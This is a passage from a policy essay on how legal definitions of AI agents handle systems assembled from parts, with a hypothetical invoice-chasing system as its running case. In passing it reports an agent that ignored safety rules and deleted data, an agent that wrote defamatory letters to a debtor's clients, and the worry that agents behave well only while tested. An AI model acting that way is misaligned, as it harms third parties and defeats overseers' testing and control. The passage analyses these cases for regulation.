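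*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on long-term planning agents, which it defines as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. Cohen and colleagues doubt that anyone can test a sufficiently capable agent of this kind in a way that is both safe and informative. An agent that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent could be dangerous. They would therefore bar developers from building agents this capable and have governments monitor the resources needed to make them.

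The Hugging Face attack, which began during a test, partly supports their worry about testing. But their proposal targets powerful systems that a developer designs to plan. In the invoice system, a simple scheduler kept the process going over a long period, and the model only had to write the next letter.

### Levels of autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, proposes using agency to help courts decide who pays. It borrows from British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind the technology when the car drives itself. Compulsory insurance pays the victim promptly, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

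In a brief, Interface proposes five levels for AI agents, based on how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and what they can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains mostly liable. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with very little human involvement, and its developers bear more of the liability, perhaps without proof of fault. The brief is inconsistent about level 3, where responsibility starts to shift towards developers in the summary but the user is still in charge in the main text.

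The invoice system's level of autonomy is hard to determine. Its narrow task of chasing debts suggests a low level, but it could search the web and email anyone without approval, which suggests a high one. Interface acknowledges that researchers cannot yet measure an agent's autonomy reliably, so experts for the wholesaler and the model developer could each defend the level that suited their client.

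Even agreement on the system's level would not settle who pays. Interface uses "developer" for everyone who builds the model, supplies the scaffold or otherwise shapes what the agent can do. That includes the wholesaler, whose staff did some of the shaping. If the invoice system were at level 5, the wholesaler would be less liable as a user but would take on some of that liability as a developer.

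The scheme could also reward carelessness. The wholesaler's system became more autonomous when staff stopped reading the letters, so a rule that gave users less liability as they gave up control would have reduced the wholesaler's liability. Interface recognises this danger and would still require users to choose and supervise their agents carefully. That is sensible, but much of the wholesaler's liability would then depend on ordinary carelessness rather than its system's level of autonomy.

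The comparison with cars also fails on approval. A British regulator must authorise a self-driving car, which arrives complete, before it goes on the road. Interface notes that no similar approval exists for AI agents. Even if one did, nobody would have known when to submit the invoice system, because it did not arrive complete.

### What the legal definitions cover

The EU AI Act defines an "AI system" but not an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents fit the definition, though they are not necessarily high-risk. The definition's breadth matters for systems whose goals nobody designed, because objectives can be "explicit or implicit" and so need not be written down. A system "may exhibit adaptiveness" but doesn't have to. The essential requirement is that it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

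The invoice system met that requirement on the day an employee first pasted an invoice into a chat window. Adding the notes, the scheduler and the connector did not affect whether it met the requirement. The Act therefore covers the system, but it has no category for the system's change from helping with drafting to collecting debts. The 2011 pricing programs fall outside the Act because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people.

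Singapore's 2026 framework describes agentic systems as planning over several steps to achieve a specified objective. The invoice system probably qualifies, because on the morning of the false accusation it searched the web, found the debtor's clients and drafted a letter to them. The wholesaler could argue that the model usually wrote one letter at a time, and that the scheduler produced the series.

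Singapore's older framework, from 2020, used a category called "human-out-of-the-loop", whose description includes the AI having full control "without the option of human override". A literal reading excludes the wholesaler's system, because staff could have paused the scheduler on any morning. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has since published a paper that covers how to share responsibility when an autonomous agent causes harm. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the paper includes tool and platform providers among the possible parties but does not prescribe one answer.

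The Hawley–Murphy bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the invoice system however it defined an agent. In a news report, 葉 describes an AI agent as an AI system that can carry out tasks autonomously. This is not statutory wording, but it would probably include the invoice system.

The bill responds to a difficulty with existing law. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made access to a computer unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not expect to use the current hacking law against incidents like the one at Hugging Face. But he doubted an amendment would help, because such laws are meant to be technology neutral. A law that names agents is not neutral in this way, and lawyers then have to argue about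 what counts as an agent.

Another American bill, from Senator Mark Warner, is more detailed and narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that Warner introduced it on 21 July and that it is before a Senate committee. The bill would let people use registered agents on large online platforms and require the agents' providers to follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records. It does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the June draft defined the agents it covered as software "expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large platform on that user's behalf, which nobody expressly authorised the invoice system to do.

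Osmond and Jego (2026) write in *Mind the Gap* that no widely adopted treaty, statute or regulation defines "agentic AI". But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by 49 US states, defines a related term, "electronic agent", as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". This definition covers both pricing programs and the invoice system, although no one would have called them agents.

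China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI define the technology by its ability to produce content such as text, images and video. The wholesaler's model would qualify whether or not staff had connected it to anything. But the measures exempt businesses that use such models without offering them as a service to the public in mainland China.

| Rule or definition | 2011 pricing programs | Invoice system | Commercial coding agent |
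|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | No | Yes, from the first draft | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | Almost certainly not | Not usually |
| Singapore's 2026 framework (voluntary) | No | Probably | Yes |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | No, as they hacked nothing | No, as it hacked nothing | Only if it causes hacking damage |
| Warner bill, agents acting for users on large platforms | No | No | Not in ordinary use |
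| "Electronic agent" in US state law | Yes | Yes | Yes, when it runs without review |

The broadest definition in the table has the mildest consequences. Calling a pricing program an electronic agent mostly confirms that it can make a contract, so nobody minds that the term includes simple scripts. If every electronic agent had to be registered or assessed for safety, the definition would have to be much narrower.

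### Parts below the threshold

Testing the four suppliers' products separately would not help, because no single product had all four of the marks of agency from Chan and colleagues. A rule that required all four would exempt each product, even if it clearly covered the assembled system.

Duties that begin when a product goes on sale have the same weakness, because the invoice system was never sold. Duties that depend on intended purpose are a little better, since the employee's prompt came close to stating a purpose. But Osmond and Jego point out that knowing an agent's purpose does not reveal the steps it will take. A system meant to get invoices paid could send a polite reminder or write to the debtor's clients.

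Size thresholds exclude the wholesaler more directly. Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* describes a bill that would let the US government pause or shut down dangerous AI systems. The bill targets companies with $500 million in revenue, or models that use $100 million of computing power. Those thresholds are reasonable for a law about national emergencies. The company that trained the wholesaler's model might well exceed them, but a government would be unlikely to shut down a widely used model to stop one accounts office from sending letters.

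### Casting the net wider

The obvious remedy is to define AI agents more broadly. In a summary of the draft bill, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) described them in terms that include software that acts by "preestablished rules". That wording could cover the pricing programs, but it might also cover automatic holiday replies to email.

The AI LEAD Act's definition is just as broad and arguably includes the scheduler. In the text published by the U.S. Congress, it begins with "any software, data system, application, tool, or utility", and the National Law Review notes that the software can stand alone or form part of a larger system. This helps with assembled systems, because a supplier cannot avoid the definition merely by selling one part. But a fixed formula in a spreadsheet might qualify too.

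A broad definition causes fewer problems in a liability law than in a law that requires paperwork in advance. Under a liability law, a spreadsheet's maker pays only if somebody proves that a defect or carelessness caused harm. But if every business had to assess each scheduled script, most would either ignore the rule or fill in the same form many times, and a regulator would struggle to find the few forms that mattered.

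A narrower definition would be easier to evade. If the rule applied only to systems that send messages without human approval, a firm could pay someone to press "send all" each morning. If it applied only to systems with a memory, the firm could delete the notes file and let the model read the sent-mail folder instead. The firm could also have one subsidiary run the model and another send the letters, so that neither appeared to operate an agent.

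A court could disregard the form of the more obvious arrangements, as courts do with some tax schemes, but this is harder when nobody meant to evade the rules. A small business might well use the sent-mail folder because it was convenient, and an employee might press "send all" believing that someone else had read the letters. A legislator who wants to prevent evasion therefore has to look at what the combined system can do, not at which company owns each part or whether a person clicks a button.

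### Regulating loops and permissions

Osmond and Jego propose to stop defining agents by their apparent reasoning. They compare eleven frameworks from governments, international bodies, researchers and a bank and find four recurring mistakes.

They object first to descriptions that attribute human judgement to software. If regulators think an agent "decides" to use personal data in a new way, they may examine its reasoning instead of asking who gave it access to the data. They also criticise the European Commission's report for defining agentic AI as a system of several agents. The invoice system used a single model, so it would not meet that definition, regardless of how much damage it did.

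Third, they criticize the idea that autonomy comes in levels. They think the important change happens when someone puts a model in a loop with tools. A rule that starts at level 4 or 5 would exempt level 3 systems that already have both. Finally, they object to the claim that agents learn from memory, since stored notes don't change the model.

They want regulators to focus on the loop, the system's instructions, its permissions and the controls that confine it. This suits the invoice system well because an inspector would not have to decide whether the software had a goal. The inspector could ask why it was allowed to email strangers, and require the wholesaler to restrict the connector to the debtor's address.

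Some of their criticisms go too far. The notes file changed how the invoice system behaved, so a regulator would have good reason to review the system again after a month. Permissions also come in degrees, and a connector that can write to one debtor is less dangerous than one that can write to anybody, even though both belong to the same loop.

Osmond and Jego are also inconsistent about instructions. They claim that a system prompt strictly limits what an agent can do, yet they dismiss a proposal for agents that check their own actions against a treaty, on the grounds that a prompt is not a hard constraint. The second position is more convincing. At PocketOS, the agent ignored written safety rules, but a token without permission to delete would have stopped it. Regulators should give much more weight to permissions than to prompts.

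Their definition of an agent would create new gaps. It requires "planning" and "defined goals", which brings back some of the language they criticise. It also describes an agent as adapting to human feedback and "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". The invoice system adapted to unpaid invoices rather than to human feedback, and nobody had given it guardrails. Taken literally, the definition excludes the systems that most need regulating. Their proposal to regulate access is better and does not depend on the definition.

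Florida may offer a version of this approach in criminal law, under a theory described by the news site Forkast that would base responsibility on practical control instead of technical requirements. That would make it harder for a firm to escape responsibility by changing one feature. But people need to know in advance what could make them criminally liable, and "practical control" gives an accounts clerk very little guidance.

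### When the product is not the problem

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for a related reason, arguing that it treats AI systems as artifacts, meaning finished products that a company can define and test before release. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries, fairly stable risks, and distinct roles for the people who make and use it, but the invoice system has none of these.

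An experiment by Anthropic shows why testing a finished product can be inadequate. In 2025 its model Claude ran an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with a newer model and better oversight, did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. People built this agent on purpose, so it is not an example of accidental assembly, but its results in one office did little to predict how it would do business in another.

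Their second criticism concerns the many hands problem. The Act relies heavily on model developers, system providers and deployers to share information, and agents widen the gaps in what each of them knows. Their third criticism is that regulators check systems only occasionally, while an agent can act at any hour, and that European governments may lack the money and technical staff to keep up.

More staff would help public agencies oversee large providers but wouldn't help much with small firms' systems, since few people would want officials to monitor every small firm's email. If agencies have limited capacity, rules that work through the default settings of widely used products look more promising than rules that need an inspector.

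### Testing a simple trigger

A rule could avoid the word "agent" and apply to any system that runs repeatedly, stores information between runs, and can take actions. Each condition is fairly easy to check, and the invoice system meets all three. But so does a nightly backup, which runs on a schedule, records which files it has copied, and can overwrite old ones. The rule therefore needs a further condition, that the system uses a model to choose its actions instead of following a rule written by a person.

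| System | Repeats | Remembers | Can act | A model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the firm's own files | No |
| 2011 pricing programs | Yes | Only through the listed prices | Yes | No |
| Invoice system before the connector | Yes | Yes | Only by searching the web | Yes |
| Invoice system with the connector | Yes | Yes | Yes, on strangers | Yes |
| Commercial coding agent | Yes | Yes, at least during a task | Yes | Yes |

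The extra condition gives sensible results here, but it excludes fixed programs that can do harm together. That seems acceptable if other law deals with them. For example, consumer protection law applies to a pricing program that repeatedly misleads customers, whether or not the program contains a model.

The memory condition is the weakest. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a single command, and would have done as much if it had forgotten everything the next day. Memory explains how the invoice system moved from reminders to accusations, but a system can make accusations without sending reminders first. Permission to act matters more, since without it a bad output cannot affect anyone until a person uses it. A better trigger for the rules might be a model's ability to affect people outside the business, or do something hard to reverse, without a person approving each action.

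The less a rule requires, the broader its trigger can be. In the earlier invoice example, the wholesaler's limit on repeated letters saved €5,500 a year overall. Suppose the rule required only a short check that cost €30 and led every business with such a system to install the limit. It would pay for itself within a year if at least one in 183 of the systems it covered resembled the wholesaler's. If the rule instead required a €5,000 risk assessment, about nine in ten would have to resemble it. A broad trigger therefore makes sense for a brief check of permissions, but not for anything like the EU's high-risk duties.

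### Who would notice

Somebody still has to realise that a system meets the conditions. At the wholesaler, that would have been the colleague who added the connector, because the notes and the scheduler were already there. If staff had installed the connector first, the last part added might have been the scheduler, which looks the least dangerous. The person who completes the system may know nothing about the earlier parts, or may have left before anyone asks about it.

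A supplier could even complete the system remotely. If the wholesaler's staff had been pasting their own notes into each prompt, the developer might have added automatic memory in an update, giving the system a new ability without anyone at the wholesaler connecting anything. A duty to reassess after every change would require the wholesaler to follow its suppliers' announcements, which small businesses rarely do.

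Official advice mostly reaches people who already know that they have an agent. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US standards agency publish guidance on securing AI agents. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to list their "agentic tools", along with each tool's credentials and network access. The wholesaler would probably have left its invoice system off a list of agentic tools, but a list of credentials and access would have included the connector's permission to email anyone. A manager could have questioned that permission without knowing what an agent was.

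The connector's maker is better placed to raise that question, because it knows when it gives software permission to write to strangers. It could ask during installation whether a person will approve the messages, and hold the first message to each new address until someone approves it.

Such a default would inconvenience businesses that send newsletters, so they would need a way to turn it off. A busy employee at the wholesaler might turn it off too. But the law would no longer depend on that employee recognising the system as an agent, and the connector's records would show who decided to let it write to strangers without review.
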